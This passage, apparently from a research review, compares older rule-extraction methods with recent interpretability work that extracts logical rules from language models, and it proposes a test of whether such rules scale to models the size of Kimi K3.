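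### What is old and what is new

Researchers have borrowed little directly from the rule-extraction work of the 1990s. Friedman and colleagues cite the 1995 taxonomy by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle and Jacobsson's 2005 review only as background, though citing them at all is unusual in this field. Their skip-gram rules come from a 2021 paper on transformer circuits by Anthropic researchers. Sovrano and colleagues cite DeepRED and ECLAIRE only for contrast.

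The similarities in method are clearer. Compile turns a weighted inequality into logic, as the last steps of MofN did. MechaRule's first stage is pedagogical, and Friedman and colleagues' method is decompositional.

However, current methods depend mostly on newer techniques. Sparse autoencoders supply the features that the rules refer to. Language models propose conditions and write programs, so an expert no longer has to supply initial rules. Researchers can also test a rule by intervening on the model, or by running the model with a program in place of one of its parts.

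Safety researchers could have tried something like Compile once large sets of sparse features became available in 2023, but Spanioli and David did so only about three years later. The neglect of rule extraction did little harm here, because a direct search for formulas did better on more tasks than Compile did.

None of this work tests the prediction that the same kind of rule should fit sparse features much better than raw units. Friedman and colleagues studied only features, while Sovrano and colleagues used a different kind of rule and studied only raw units.

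### How far the rules are from today's leading models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and uses 104 billion of those weights for each token. It is a reasonable stand-in for the best closed models because Epoch AI estimates that the best models with public weights have been about four months behind them in 2026.

| Work | Largest model | Kimi K3 is larger by about | What the rules describe |
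|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 23,000 times | When a feature in a head's output is active |
| Hayes and colleagues | Llama-3B | 900 times | Where a head looks |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 400 times | When ablating a unit changes the answer |
| Spanioli and David | Gemma-2-9B | 300 times | When a monitor raises an alarm |

As the models in the table get larger, the rules describe less of what the model computes. Only the rules for GPT-2 small connect a head's input to its output.

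Architecture can be an obstacle as well as size. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and 69 of them use a type of attention that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each position with every earlier one. The attention score that Friedman and colleagues derived doesn't apply to those layers without changes.

Researchers who study the largest models have tended to explain them in plain English instead of rules. For example, natural language autoencoders turn a model's activations into a written explanation, then check it by trying to reconstruct the activations from the text. They have been used to explain the behaviour of a frontier model. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation can contain enough information to reconstruct the activations and still be wrong about what they do. An explanation written as rules would be easier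 to check for such errors.

To show that rules scale, researchers would have to extract them for the same behaviour, such as multi-digit addition, from a series of models with perhaps 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion weights. The rules would need to cover the whole path from the prompt to the answer, across several layers. When the rules replace the parts of the model they describe, the model should give the same answers to unseen problems, including the same wrong ones, and do much better than if those parts were deleted. The number of rules would also have to stay roughly constant as the models grow. Sawant and Krejčí describe a similar requirement for neurosymbolic systems, whose rule sets should stay small however large the data set becomes. If the number of rules for addition grew with the number of weights, nobody could read them for a model the size of Kimi K3, even if they were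 all correct.
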